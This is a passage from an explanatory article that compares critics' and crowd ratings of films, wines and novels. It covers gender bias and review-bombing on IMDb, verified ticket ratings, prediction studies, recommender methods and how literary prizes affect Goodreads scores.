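Men cast most of the votes on IMDb, and several researchers have asked whether this lowers the ratings of films about women. *Bad Apples on Rotten Tomatoes* (Aguiar, 2026, *Marketing Science*) compared critics' ratings with crowd ratings from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. It covered 12,657 films, according to a summary by Aguiar, and classified them in several ways, most simply by whether the lead actor was a woman.

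Critics rated male-led and female-led films about equally, but IMDb users rated male-led films higher. On a scale from 10 to 100, IMDb users rated male-led films 2.4 points higher than critics did and female-led films 0.4 points lower, according to Aguiar's *Online Appendix for Bad Apples on Rotten Tomatoes*. That 2.7-point difference is about a quarter of a point on IMDb's own 1-to-10 scale. It is too small to explain most disagreements over individual films, but it can easily change a ranking because IMDb users compare films by tenths of a point.

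Much of the difference came from the lowest possible rating. Male users gave it to female-led films over 50% more often than to male-led films, while female users showed no such pattern. On average, men provided 79% of a film's IMDb ratings, and about 74% even for female-led films. Aguiar also checked whether female-led films might differ in ways that men like less, such as their plots, by looking separately at films written by men and by women. The results were similar for both, which makes differences in content a less likely explanation, though two films by male writers can still tell very different kinds of story.

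The mostly male crowd cannot fully explain the gap between critic and audience scores, because most critics are men too. *Thumbs Down 2022* (Center for the Study of Women in Television and Film, 2022) found that 69% of American reviewers on Rotten Tomatoes were men. It also found that male reviewers gave slightly higher ratings to films with male protagonists, but Follows's *Do male and female critics judge films differently?* found that a critic's gender made little or no difference to the average rating. Critics also differ from anonymous voters in having a professional reputation to protect.

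Aguiar used Rotten Tomatoes' verified ratings to compare two kinds of crowd on one site. The figures below show how far each crowd's ratings were above or below the critics', on a scale from 10 to 100.

| Rotten Tomatoes users | Male-led films | Female-led films |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | +7.8 | +7.3 |
| Unverified | +3.0 | −1.2 |

Relative to critics, unverified users penalised female-led films by 4.3 points and verified users by 0.4. Aguiar concludes that a particular group of online raters causes the gap, not a general bias against films about women. The estimates point in that direction, but his statement that verified reviewers show no gender bias is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval for verified users runs from a penalty of about 4 points to an advantage of about 3. The contrast also depends on which films count as female-led. When he counted any film with a woman among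 its top three actors, the penalties were 2.5 points for unverified users and 1.8 for verified users, and neither was statistically significant.

Other research suggests that some of the difference is ordinary preference. *Status and consensus* (Stroube and Waguespack, 2024), a study of 383 million ratings, found that men rated female-led films more negatively than women did. In an experiment described by Maryland Today, the two researchers showed 800 people invented film plots with randomly assigned male or female leads. People were less keen to see the versions with female leads, even though there was no campaign against these films. Waguespack also suspects that some men's ratings reflect dislike of the idea of a film rather than their view of its quality.

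Audience ratings and ticket sales can diverge. *On-Screen Inertia* (2026), a study of Hollywood films since 1900, found that films with more women in the cast had modestly lower audience ratings, mainly in action films and thrillers, but no matching loss of profit. This fits the idea that people who rate films online differ from those who pay to see them. Profit is an indirect measure of audience opinion, though, since it also depends on what a film cost to make.

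### Political and fan voting

Some people rate a film to change its score rather than to report what they thought of it. Gavia Baker-Whitelaw reported in the Daily Dot that users flooded the IMDb page for the 2023 remake of *The Little Mermaid* with low ratings as part of a racist backlash against its star, Halle Bailey. The simple average was 4.7 out of 10, but IMDb published a weighted rating of 7.0 and a notice about unusual voting. If genuine ratings averaged 7.0 and every campaigner gave the lowest mark of 1, about 38% of the votes must have come from the campaign.

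IMDb's weighting does not always make such a difference. Follows describes *Queen Cleopatra*, a four-part series with a Black actress in the title role. It has an IMDb rating of 1.2 out of 10, and 93.7% of its 88,000 votes are for one star. Critics were unenthusiastic too, but less harsh, giving it a Metascore of 45 out of 100. Its director, Tina Gharavi, blames a coordinated and politically motivated campaign. When she complained, IMDb replied that it had calculated the rating by the same method it uses for every other title. IMDb can try to detect fake accounts and sudden bursts of votes, but it has no obvious way to tell whether a real person watched the series before rating it.

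Fans also push scores up. Follows analysed 85 million votes on 73,000 films and looked for films with unusually large shares of one-star or ten-star votes, compared with films from the same country with similar averages. Over 10% of films met his definition, but campaigns didn't necessarily distort all of them. His threshold was two standard deviations above the norm, and if the shares were normally distributed and unrelated, about 4.5% of films would exceed it on at least one of the two measures by chance. Some films also deserve extreme votes. More than half of the votes for *The Shawshank Redemption* are tens, and few people would attribute that to a campaign.

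War films had the most abnormal voting, which Follows attributes to their stories about politics and national history. Voting campaigns like these can create a very large score gap for one film and leave most others unaffected, so they explain famous disagreements much better than they explain the small, widespread differences between genres.

### What verified tickets fix

Verified ratings are harder to fake because the rater has to buy a ticket. Rotten Tomatoes introduced them in May 2019, and the Popcornmeter shows them by default where they are available. The site links a rating to a purchase through the email address on the buyer's Fandango account, and verifies only one rating per transaction.

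The verified-rating system leaves out many viewers. It covers only tickets bought through Fandango in the United States, so it cannot verify someone who bought a ticket from another seller, saw the film abroad or watched it on a streaming service. If one person buys tickets for four friends, only the buyer can post a verified rating. A ticket also does not prove that the buyer saw the film.

Verification probably blocks hostile campaigns better than friendly ones. People who despise a film's politics may not want to buy a ticket, but its supporters may gladly buy one, and their ratings will count as verified. Verification also doesn't remove self-selection, because most people buy tickets for films they expect to like. In Aguiar's data, verified users rated male-led films 4.7 points higher than unverified users did. Some of that difference may come from keeping out hostile voters, but the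 verified ratings were also further from the critics'.

If Shaw's comparison used the score that Rotten Tomatoes displays by default, its audience figures from mid-2019 onwards came only from verified ticket buyers, while the earlier ones came from anyone who chose to vote. Audience scores for blockbusters could therefore have stayed near 80% even if audiences had begun to like the films less.

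## What people admire, enjoy and watch, and whose ratings predict it

Critics' ratings of films can agree closely with a crowd's and still be poor predictors of which films draw large audiences, or of which film a particular person will enjoy. In 1999 Morris Holbrook, a marketing professor at Columbia University, found that film critics and ordinary consumers emphasise different criteria, but that the relationship between critics' judgments and popular appeal is weak but positive. This counts against the old complaint that commerce debases culture by serving the lowest common denominator, which would imply a negative relationship.

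Studies of music, theatre and film mostly found the same weak relationship between experts' judgments and the public's. Holbrook calls this "little taste", meaning that if experts' judgments define good taste, the public has some, but not much. In *The Role of Ordinary Evaluations in the Market for Popular Culture*, Holbrook (2005) proposed that an intermediate step weakens the relationship. People may recognise much the same excellence as critics do, but not always enjoy or recommend what they admire.

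### Judged excellence as the link

Holbrook and Addis summarise a music experiment that measured judgments of excellence and enjoyment separately, without the marketing budgets that complicate research on films. Trained musicians and one group of students judged the excellence of 200 performances of "My Funny Valentine", and another group of students rated how enjoyable they were. The musicians' judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with the students' judgments of excellence, but only 0.37 with the students' enjoyment. Measured agreement with the experts therefore depended on which question the students answered. The published coefficients also imply a correlation of about 0.61 between the two groups of students, so enjoyment did not simply follow perceived excellence, although noise accounts for part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

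For films, Holbrook and Addis arranged their measures in order of time. They took critics' scores from reviews that mostly appeared on release, average IMDb ratings from the first couple of years, and the number of IMDb votes from the next couple of years. With their index of screens, takings and rentals as the measure of market success, the correlations for the 219 films from 2000 were:

| | Average IMDb rating | Number of IMDb votes | Market success |
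|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' score | 0.917 | 0.250 | −0.292 |
| Average IMDb rating | | 0.310 | −0.283 |
| Number of IMDb votes | | | 0.603 |

To see how the 0.250 arises, Holbrook and Addis predicted the number of votes from both kinds of score at once. With every measure converted to standard scores, the equation is:

votes = 0.508 × IMDb rating − 0.216 × critics' score

A film that critics rate one standard deviation higher has, on average, an IMDb rating 0.917 standard deviations higher. The equation turns that into 0.917 × 0.508, or 0.466, standard deviations more votes. This is the indirect path from critics' praise to popularity, through judged excellence. The direct path is −0.216, and the two add up to the original correlation:

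0.917 × 0.508 − 0.216 ≈ 0.250

The direct path of −0.216 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so Holbrook and Addis conclude that judged excellence accounts for the whole relationship. If the direct path were negative, critics' favourites would attract fewer votes than other films with the same IMDb rating.

The sum is not evidence for this, because it works for any three sets of scores. Reversing the order of critics and IMDb voters gives 0.917 × (−0.216) + 0.508 ≈ 0.310, which is the correlation between IMDb ratings and votes. The evidence is that critics' scores don't detectably improve a prediction based on IMDb ratings, while IMDb ratings do improve one based on critics' scores. But this could simply be because the ratings and the votes both come from users of one website, and so share whatever is peculiar to those users. Critics' scores and IMDb ratings are also so similar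 that their separate contributions are hard to estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.508 runs from about 0.19 to 0.83.

Holbrook and Addis have data on films, not on the behaviour of individual viewers, and they do not claim that people read reviews, form a judgment and then recommend the film.

### What the control for market success changes

Films with wide releases and high takings got lower scores from critics but more votes on IMDb. This hides some of the relationship between praise and votes. Holbrook and Addis therefore removed the part of each measure that market success predicts, and correlated what was left:

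[0.250 − (−0.292 × 0.603)] / √[(1 − 0.292²) × (1 − 0.603²)] ≈ 0.56

Squaring the two correlations shows that critics' scores account for about 31% of the variation in votes after the control for market success, compared with 6% before it. Holbrook and Addis call this "good taste". They found similar results in a second sample, 192 films from 2003. Critics' scores had a correlation of 0.874 with IMDb ratings and 0.260 with the number of votes, and the correlation with votes rose to 0.546 after the control for market success.

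Controlling for market success also changes what the vote count measures. Box-office takings and rentals largely reflect how many people watched a film, so among films with equal market success, the vote count becomes something like votes per viewer. That may be a fair measure of enthusiasm among people who saw the film, but it leaves out what people choose to see. Critics were slightly at odds with the public on those choices, as their scores had a correlation of −0.29 with market success in 2000 and −0.31 in 2003. Distribution explains some of this, because people can't easily watch a film that opens on few screens.

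Votes per viewer also depend on more than enthusiasm. *A Statistical Measure of a Population's Propensity to Engage* reports that Yahoo Movies users posted an average of 79 ratings a week per million viewers, with a range of 4 to 1,738. If the kind of people who vote on IMDb are drawn to acclaimed films, those films will collect extra votes even if the wider audience didn't like them more.

### Whether IMDb voters stand for the public

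The 0.917 figure depends on the same voters, who chose which films to watch and rate, and many could have read the reviews first. Their taste may also be closer to the critics' than the public's is. In the 2003 sample, IMDb ratings correlated at 0.874 with critics' scores but only 0.775 with ratings by Yahoo users. Two collections of critics' scores, from Rotten Tomatoes and Yahoo, correlated at 0.945. *Investigating polarisation in critic and audience review scores* (Day and Kim, 2023) likewise found that, for 225 films released between 2002 and 2016, the critic scores on Rotten Tomatoes and Metacritic were closer to each other than to audience scores.

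*Do professional movie critics evaluate films the same way* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a 2009 study in which Jonathan Plucker and colleagues compared film ratings by professional critics, website users and 169 undergraduates. The study covered 680 films, with critics' scores from Metacritic and users' ratings from the film sites IMDb and Box Office Mojo. The critics were the harshest and the students the most generous, with the website users in between. Students who had seen more films tended to be stricter than other students, but on average they were still more generous than the critics and website users.

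The correlations follow the same order, but they are weaker evidence than the differences in severity for a continuum of taste in which students are furthest from critics. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) report correlations of 0.72 between critics and IMDb users, 0.65 between IMDb users and students, and 0.43 between critics and students. If the students valued what IMDb users value, and their ratings differed only through noise, their correlation with critics would be about 0.72 × 0.65, or 0.47, which is close to the actual 0.43.

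Holbrook and Addis treat IMDb users as ordinary consumers, but Kaufman and colleagues suggest they could be quasi-experts, people with more experience than novices but no recognised standing as experts. If so, the 0.917 mostly reflects agreement between experts and quasi-experts, and the students' 0.43, which noise has probably lowered, is more relevant to people with no special interest in film.

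Kaufman and colleagues had ten professional writers, 41 quasi-experts (such as English teachers) and 106 students rate the creativity of 205 short stories by college students. The quasi-experts' average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the writers', compared with 0.72 for the average of all 106 students. For random groups of ten students, the correlation averaged 0.56 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.76, so a small group of novices can't be relied on to match the experts.

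Adding more raters does not always bring a group's average closer to the experts'. Kaufman and colleagues also describe an earlier study of poems, in which the average rating from more than 100 novices had a reliability of 0.94 but a correlation of only 0.22 with the experts' average. Correcting for noise in both groups raises the correlation to just 0.25. With so many novices, the average reliably captured their shared preferences, but these had little to do with what the poetry experts valued.

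Another way to compare experts with the public is to see whose judgments last. In *On the Perceived Quality of Movies*, Ginsburgh and Weyers (1999) studied films from 1950 to 1970 and found that the Cannes festival's judgments of quality were short-lived, as were the American Academy's to a lesser degree. Consumers seemed consistent over time. This is a reason to be cautious about using Academy Awards as an outside measure of quality, as the study of strict and lenient IMDb users did. It is weaker evidence against critics in general, because a festival jury is a small group that judges once, and an average of 80 critics might last much better.

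### Predicting what one viewer will enjoy

Someone choosing a film wants to know whether they will like it themselves, but averages describe groups. Pascal Wallisch, a psychologist at New York University, and Jake Whritner studied this in *Strikingly Low Agreement in the Appraisal of Motion Pictures* (*Projections*, 2017). They gave people a sample of films and asked how much they had liked the ones they had already seen. According to Washington Square News' *Don't Judge a Film by its Rating* (2017), 3,204 people each rated about 50 of the 209 films. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 42 critics and rating sites.

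Wallisch gives the main correlations in The Creativity Post's *Predicting Movie Taste*:

| Predictor | Person predicted | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Another viewer | Viewer | 0.26 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Viewer | 0.33 |
| IMDb | Viewer | 0.49 |
| Another critic | Critic | 0.39 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Critic | 0.55 |

In New York University's *Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic* (2017), two viewers typically disagreed about a film by 1.25 stars on a scale from 0 to 4. Individual critics, even Roger Ebert, one of America's best-known reviewers, predicted a viewer's ratings no better than a randomly chosen participant did. Wallisch and Whritner conclude that something about being a critic makes a person's recommendations unsuitable for predicting ordinary people's taste.

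Critics' average ratings correlate at 0.917 with those of IMDb voters, even though individual viewers' ratings correlate with each other at only 0.26, mostly because averaging removes personal taste. Each viewer's rating can be treated as a part that viewers share plus a personal part, which includes mood and faulty memory as well as taste. A correlation of 0.26 between viewers means that the shared part makes up about 26% of the variation in their ratings and the personal part about 74%. The 0.917 is a correlation between averages, so it reflects how closely what critics have in common matches what IMDb voters have in common.

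Under the same model, even a noise-free average of all viewers' ratings would have a correlation of √0.26, or about 0.51, with a single viewer's ratings. IMDb's 0.49 is close to that limit, so a site could predict ratings much better for viewers like these only by showing different people different scores.

Under this model, even if critics and viewers had exactly the same shared taste, one critic's ratings would correlate with one viewer's at only √(0.39 × 0.26), or about 0.32. That is not much higher than the 0.26 correlation between two viewers, so Ebert's failure to beat a random participant isn't good evidence that he was out of touch with the public.

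The figure for Rotten Tomatoes is better evidence of a real difference, because averaging removes most of the critics' personal tastes. If critics' and viewers' shared tastes had a correlation of 0.917, the site's scores should have had a correlation of about 0.917 × 0.51, or 0.47, with a single viewer's ratings. The actual correlation was only 0.33, which implies a correlation of about 0.65 between the site's scores and the participants' shared taste. Wallisch and Whritner asked about liking, while IMDb's scale at the time of the earlier study was for rating excellence, and the experiment with "My Funny Valentine" suggests that this difference alone could matter a good deal. Wallisch and Whritner's participants may also have been less like critics than IMDb voters are.

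The 0.26 probably understates how much people would agree if they all watched the same films. Participants rated only films they had chosen to see, which narrows the range of their ratings and usually lowers correlations. But agreement seems modest even when people do watch the same films. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, people's overall ratings of dance and landscape films correlated with the other participants' average at 0.31 to 0.54, depending on the type of film, the group and the session. This is similar to IMDb's 0.49. The corresponding figures for still images were 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. Taste in films may be much more personal than taste in faces, though dance and landscape films are not a close substitute for films with a plot.

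A few of Wallisch and Whritner's participants, whom they call "superpredictors", predicted other viewers' ratings about as well as the best crowd averages did. With over 3,000 participants, some will look exceptional partly by luck, so they should be tested on films that weren't used to select them. Wallisch recommends finding a "movie-twin", someone with similar taste who has seen films you haven't. Plucker and colleagues similarly suggested that the best guide varies from person to person, and might be a famous critic, the users of a film site or a best friend.

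### Choosing advisers for one drinker

Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on wine in *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*. They combined Vivino ratings with critics' early scores for 1,978 Bordeaux wines, counting each vintage separately. The 14 critics (some of them publications) had scored about 53% of the wines on average. The 120 amateurs had each rated more than 50 wines, but on average only about 5% of the total.

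The researchers used a standard method called k-nearest neighbours, where k is the number of advisers. It works in these steps:

1. Convert each person's ratings to standard scores.
2. Set aside ten wines that the target person has rated.
3. Use the remaining wines to calculate the correlation between the target and every other person. This is their similarity. Pairs with five or fewer wines in common get the target's average similarity instead.
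4. For each wine set aside, find the k most similar people who have rated it. If someone near the top of the list hasn't, move down to the next person.
5. Average those people's scores, giving more weight to those more similar to the target.

The weighted average is

predicted score = Σ(similarityᵖ × adviser's score) / Σ(similarityᵖ)

where p controls how much similarity matters, and anyone with a negative similarity gets no weight. Suppose three advisers have similarities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and their standard scores for a wine are 1, 0 and −1. If p is 0, all three count equally and the prediction is 0. If p is 1, it is (0.6 − 0.2) / 1.2, or 0.33. If p is 2, the most similar adviser counts for even more and the prediction rises to 0.57. Setting k to 1 means following one "twin", while setting k to everyone and p to 0 gives a plain crowd average.

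To measure success, Analytis and colleagues took all 45 possible pairs of the ten wines and counted how often the method picked the wine the person had rated higher. Guessing would be right half the time. They repeated this 1,000 times with different wines set aside.

Critics' ratings alone predicted amateurs' choices better than other amateurs' ratings alone, by more than three percentage points for the average amateur, regardless of how many similar raters (k) were used. Following the single most similar critic was more than one point better than averaging several similar amateurs. Wallisch and Whritner found the opposite for films, where the crowd did best.

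The correlations help to explain this. The average correlation was 0.60 between two critics, 0.27 between two amateurs, and 0.36 between a critic and an amateur. A random critic was therefore a better guide to an amateur's taste than another amateur was. Critics' scores contain less that is personal or random, so this need not mean that critics understand amateurs better than other amateurs do. Dividing 0.36 by √(0.60 × 0.27) gives a correlation of about 0.89 between the two groups' shared tastes, far above the 0.5 to 0.6 estimated earlier from Vivino averages. The most likely reason is that these amateurs were enthusiasts who had rated dozens of Bordeaux wines and may have read the critics, while the Vivino averages include casual drinkers.

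Averaging makes amateurs more useful as their number grows, and it does less for critics, who already agree with one another. If r is the correlation between an adviser and the target, and s is the correlation between two advisers, the average of n advisers has a correlation with the target of r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)s). With the wine figures, that gives:

| Number of advisers | Amateurs | Critics |
|---|---|---|
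| 1 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 14 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

By this calculation, amateurs overtake critics once there are about eight advisers. But the average wine had ratings from only about six of the 120 amateurs, compared with seven or eight of the 14 critics. The critics' advantage could therefore be largely due to so few amateurs having rated each wine. The calculation is rough because it assumes advisers are chosen at random rather than for their similarity to the target.

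It would also explain why films are different. IMDb can average thousands of ratings per film, far more than a crowd should need to overtake a panel of critics. Analytis and colleagues cite a study by Amatriain and colleagues, which applied the same kind of method to films and found that recommendations based on a large database of amateurs were slightly more accurate than those based on selected critics. Analytis and colleagues suggest that this is because almost anyone can afford to gain experience with films, while good Bordeaux is expensive. The number of ratings per item and the raters' experience probably both matter, but their effects can't be separated by comparing one study of wine with one of films.

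Combining critics and amateurs gave the best predictions for amateurs, but only with five or more advisers, and only by a small margin. With fewer advisers, adding amateurs made the predictions worse than using critics alone. Amateurs who seem to have matching tastes often agree by chance. If people had chosen their wines independently, two amateurs would have had four or five in common on average, while an amateur and a critic would have had about 50. A correlation based on six wines has a standard error of roughly 0.4, compared with about 0.12 for one based on 50. Searching 119 other amateurs for the most similar one will therefore tend to find someone who happened to agree on a handful of bottles. This makes Wallisch's advice to find a movie-twin hard to follow in practice, although two friends who have both seen a hundred films have much more evidence of whether their tastes match.

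The best source also varied by person. For some amateurs it was the one or two critics whose taste was most similar to theirs, and for others it was amateurs alone. About 15 to 20 of the amateurs were more typical of amateur taste than the average critic was. Analytis and colleagues suggest that Vivino could look for and encourage such people.

Influence depended on how many wines someone had scored, as well as on how many drinkers they resembled. The method looked up Jeff Leve's scores more often than any other critic's, but he had scored only 40% of the wines, so it often had to use someone else's score. Decanter had scored the most wines and had the most influence, even though its scores agreed least with Vivino's averages in the comparison by Kopsacheilis and colleagues.

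## Reader ratings, prizes and critics' judgments of books

Books have no equivalent of the Metascore, since critics seldom give novels a number. Many books get no professional reviews, and some of the experts who matter most to a novel's reputation, such as teachers and anthology editors, may never review it. Researchers therefore use measurable proxies for expert opinion, such as prizes, places on college syllabuses and good newspaper reviews, but these don't measure the same thing.

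*Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 proxies for expert and popular opinion, using over 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. The table describes the main proxies, along with newspaper reviews, which the study did not use.

| Proxy | Who decides | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper and magazine reviews | An editor picks the book and a reviewer judges it | First opinions, around the time of publication |
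| Prizes and their shortlists | A small jury | That jury's view of the best recent books |
| College syllabuses | Thousands of teachers | Usefulness for teaching |
| Anthologies, such as the Norton | A few editors | An author's place in literary history |
| Classics series, such as Penguin's | A publisher | Lasting reputation and steady sales |
| Library holdings | Librarians, partly in response to borrowers | A mixture of expert choice and popular demand |
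| Bestseller lists | Book buyers, through a trade magazine | Commercial success |

Most of the proxies for expert judgment only record whether a novel is on a list, so they can't show whether experts prefer one listed novel to another. The Norton Anthology and syllabus proxies are also crude, because Feldkamp and colleagues counted every novel by a listed author. A great writer's failures therefore count as part of the canon, the body of work that experts treat as most important.

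The choice of proxy can also affect which authors appear successful. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025) cites Verboord's research on American, French and German literature between 1960 and 2009, which found that women were better represented on bestseller lists than among literary prize winners. Juries may have undervalued women's books, or women may have written more of the popular genres that literary prizes ignore, but the lists alone aren't enough to tell which.

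### Professional reviewers and Amazon reviewers

Newspaper reviews are the closest thing books have to a critic score. In *What makes a critic tick?* (2013), Dobrescu, Luca and Motta studied what influences these reviews besides the quality of the book. The three economists analysed hundreds of reviews from 40 newspapers and magazines and compared them with Amazon consumer reviews, according to Publetariat's *What Makes a Critic Tick?* (2012). Experts and consumers agreed in aggregate about a book's quality, as The Billfold's *Everyone’s a (Good) Critic* (2012) reports, but Amazon's reviewers were kinder to new authors.

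Marginal Revolution's *Amazon vs. expert reviews of a book* (2012) reports that professional critics were more positive about authors who had won prizes and about those the press mentioned often. Critics may defer to famous names, or prizewinners may write better books in ways that critics notice and other readers don't. Amazon's reviewers were kind to new authors, and the reason is just as unclear. A first novel's ratings may benefit because the author has no reputation to attract people who would not otherwise read it, but reviews by the author's friends may raise the ratings more.

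Critics' reviews also depended on where the author worked. *What Makes a Critic Tick?* reports that a newspaper or magazine was 25% more likely than other outlets to review a book by one of its own writers, and that its ratings of such books were roughly 5% higher (about 73 or 74 out of 100 instead of 70, for example). Dobrescu and colleagues concluded that outlets were serving their audiences, who like books by the journalists they already read, rather than doing favours for colleagues. If so, the reviews partly reflect what a particular group of readers will enjoy, as specialised film critics' reviews may.

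Favours may still influence reviews in general. Chong's study of how book critics work found that they worried about the authors they reviewed, many of whom were fellow writers who might one day review them. Incentives can also distort crowd scores. Publishers and competitors can post false reviews on Amazon, and infoDOCKET's *Who Decides What Is Read on Goodreads?* (2025) describes research into the growth of sponsored and incentivised reviews on Goodreads. Overall agreement between critics and crowds is therefore some evidence that both respond to the books, since most of these pressures would not be expected to favour the same titles. Publicity is an exception because it can influence both groups.

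### What winning a prize does to a book's ratings

Readers' ratings of a book fall after it wins a prize, although critics may favour prizewinning authors. In *The Paradox of Publicity*, Kovács and Sharkey (2014) studied Goodreads ratings of 64 English-language books that won or were shortlisted for the Booker Prize, the National Book Award or the PEN/Faulkner Award between 2007 and 2011. They divided the books into 32 pairs, each with a winner and a book that lost to it. A news report reproduced by Mismatched Bookends (2014) gives the total number of reader reviews as 38,817.

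The pairing helps to separate the effect of winning from other changes. The same jury admired both books, and both received publicity from the shortlist. If every novel's ratings drift downwards as its keenest readers finish and more casual ones arrive, both books in a pair should show the drift. The effect of winning is therefore the difference between two changes:

effect of winning = change in the winner's rating − change in the runner-up's rating

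According to Dawn, the winners' average ratings fell by about 0.25 points on the five-point scale over the two years after the award, while the runners-up kept their high ratings. Pacific Standard's *Can Book Awards Poison Reader Reviews?* uses the word "plummeted" for this drop. The drop is small on a five-point scale, but Goodreads averages lie close together. In the data that Feldkamp and colleagues collected, only about 0.2 points separate the average Pulitzer-listed novel from the average novel by a Penguin Classics author.

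Kovács and Sharkey's main explanation is that a prize attracts readers whose tastes don't fit the book. One of their examples is Julian Barnes' *The Sense of an Ending*, which won the Booker in 2011. Before the award, most of its readers presumably liked Barnes or quiet literary novels. Afterwards, someone who normally reads thrillers might have bought it because of the prize sticker on the cover.

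These new readers can cause the fall by rating the book only somewhat lower than other readers do. Suppose a novel averages 4.0 before winning, and the prize attracts 60% of the people who rate it afterwards. If the other 40% still give it 4.0 on average, the new ratings will average 3.75 if the readers attracted by the prize give it about 3.6.

According to Chicago Booth Review (2014), Kovács and Sharkey tested this explanation by predicting each reader's rating of a book from that reader's past ratings of other books in the same genre. The predicted ratings for winners and losers were equivalent before the prize announcement, but lower for winners afterwards. Because the predictions came from ratings of other books, the drop must reflect a change in who was reading the winning books, not a change in readers' opinions of them. This method measures self-selection unusually directly, whereas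 most studies of online ratings have to infer it.

### Whether disappointment explains the fall

A prize may also make readers expect too much. University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews* lists raised expectations as a third possible explanation, alongside poor fit and a snob effect, in which people who value exclusivity turn against a book once it becomes popular. Disappointment would lower actual ratings without lowering predicted ones. The drop in predicted ratings therefore shows that poor fit was part of the cause, though other causes may have contributed.

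Sharkey told Chicago Booth Review that the negative effect of winning disappeared once the statistical model accounted for both the change in readers' tastes and the book's rise in popularity. This doesn't rule out disappointment, because a book that suddenly has many more readers probably also has more advertising, more recommendations and higher expectations. The popularity variable could therefore include the effects of disappointment as well as those of snobbery. It could also reflect some mismatch between readers and the book that the predictions missed, since a person's ratings of other books in a genre are only a rough guide to their taste.

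The wine experiments give a reason to doubt that higher expectations would lower a book's ratings, because people usually liked a wine more when they believed it was expensive. If a prize sticker worked like a price tag, winning would raise a book's ratings. But a novel takes hours to read, so the reader's own reaction has more time to outweigh the sticker, and a prize may lead people to judge more strictly than a high price does. A better test would compare actual with predicted ratings, both for readers who knew about the prize before they started the book and for those who didn't.

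The fall in a book's ratings after it wins a prize complicates any comparison between juries and crowds. In wine, a famous label can make crowds and critics appear to agree more than their tastes do. A prize can make them appear to agree less, because the jury's praise attracts readers who then lower the book's crowd score. A researcher who looked up the book's Goodreads average several years later would find a lower score than readers gave it before the award, even if no reader had changed their mind.

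A prize still makes a book more likely to attract both Goodreads ratings and scholarly attention, according to research by Manshel and colleagues cited by Feldkamp and colleagues. These benefits are not guaranteed. Public Books' *Who Cares about Literary Prizes?* plotted 70 prize finalists by these two measures and found every combination of high and low, including some books that almost no Goodreads users or scholars had noticed.

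### How good and how literary a novel is

Goodreads collects a single star rating from each reader, but the Dutch National Reader Survey asked two questions about each novel, as reported in *Literary quality in the eye of the Dutch reader* (Koolen, van Dalen-Oskam and colleagues, 2020). Almost 14,000 people took part in 2013, according to The Riddle of Literary Quality's *The Riddle in PLOS One*. They marked the novels they had read on a list of 400 recent ones and rated each for overall quality and literary quality. They could also rate novels they hadn't read but had an opinion about. Van Dalen-Oskam's *Comparing Perceptions of Literary Quality* describes this design and its use in a British survey that ran from 2020 to 2022.

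Respondents agreed more about how literary a novel was than about how good it was, and the literary ratings were also easier to predict. Feldkamp and colleagues, who summarise this result, describe the ratings of overall quality slightly loosely as ratings of how "enjoyable" a novel is. Carelessness in filling in the survey probably doesn't explain the difference, because it should have affected both sets of answers.

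Genre strongly influenced the literary ratings. Respondents tended to rate literary novels highest, thrillers lower and romantic novels lowest. Part of the consensus may therefore come from labels that readers see before they start reading. Feldkamp and colleagues point out that publishers and critics often relabel prestigious horror as "gothic" or "literary fiction", and that novels by women are more likely to get a less prestigious label such as "romantic fiction". If readers judge literary quality by the label, they will agree with one another and with the experts without having judged the writing independently.

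Other research suggests that the writing matters too, since computer models can partly predict readers' appreciation from a novel's style. But style varies with genre, so a model that can recognise a thriller from its sentences will predict a middling literary rating even if readers were responding only to the cover. The opinions about unread novels could help separate the effect of the writing from that of reputation, because they must come from reputation. If people who had not read a novel gave it the same literary rating as people who had, that would suggest reputation alone could produce the consensus.

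Readers may disagree about overall quality because they want different things from fiction. The survey also asked people about six statements on what mattered to them in a novel, such as being swept away or facing an intellectual challenge. Allen Riddell analysed the answers with methods originally used to study voting, and according to Feldkamp and colleagues, the resulting work identified two broad types of reader. An average over both types may not describe either well.

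### The classics according to Goodreads

Goodreads users also sort books onto virtual shelves they name themselves, and "classics" is among the ten most popular shelf names. Walsh and Antoniak (2021), in *The Goodreads “Classics”*, combined the 100 works that users had most often tagged as classics with the 100 classics they read most in one week of September 2019. The two lists shared 56 titles, leaving 144 different works.

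This crowd-made canon looked a lot like a school one. More than a third of its authors were on a recommended reading list for Advanced Placement English, a programme of college-level courses in American high schools. About half were among the 200 authors whom college teachers assign most often. The biggest difference in subject matter was that the crowd's canon included popular fiction, such as Frank Herbert's *Dune* and Stephen King's *The Shining*. Most of these popular books came from the list of what people were reading that week, so popular fiction was less prominent among the works users had most often called classics.

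It was also less racially diverse than the teachers' lists. Walsh and Antoniak classed almost 94% of the authors as white, compared with 80% of those on the college syllabuses and 70% of those recommended for Advanced Placement. They suggest that people remember the books they had to read at school, or imagine everyone had to read, rather than those that teachers assign now. If so, the crowd agrees with experts about which books are classics partly because it learned the canon from an earlier generation of experts, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the books are good.

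Experts' opinion of a book can influence how readers rate it. Walsh and Antoniak collected 127,855 reviews, about 900 for each work, and quote a reader called Bren who gave Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* three stars in deference to its status as a classic. Seeing other users criticise famous books later gave her the confidence to lower her rating to two, which she said was what she really felt.

Walsh and Antoniak warn that the Goodreads reviews they collected are not a representative sample. The site showed visitors at most 300 reviews of a book in any one sort order, so the sample consists of the oldest reviews, the newest and those displayed by default. The default reviews had more likes and comments than the others, and their prominence helped them get even more. A visitor who reads them to find out what the public thinks will mostly see long reviews by a small group of popular users.

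### Star ratings compared with canons and prize lists

Goodreads users agree with teachers about which books are classics, but they don't give those books especially high ratings. Feldkamp and colleagues calculated the average Goodreads rating of the novels on each of their lists. The prize lists in this table include finalists as well as winners.

| Novels | Number | Average Goodreads rating |
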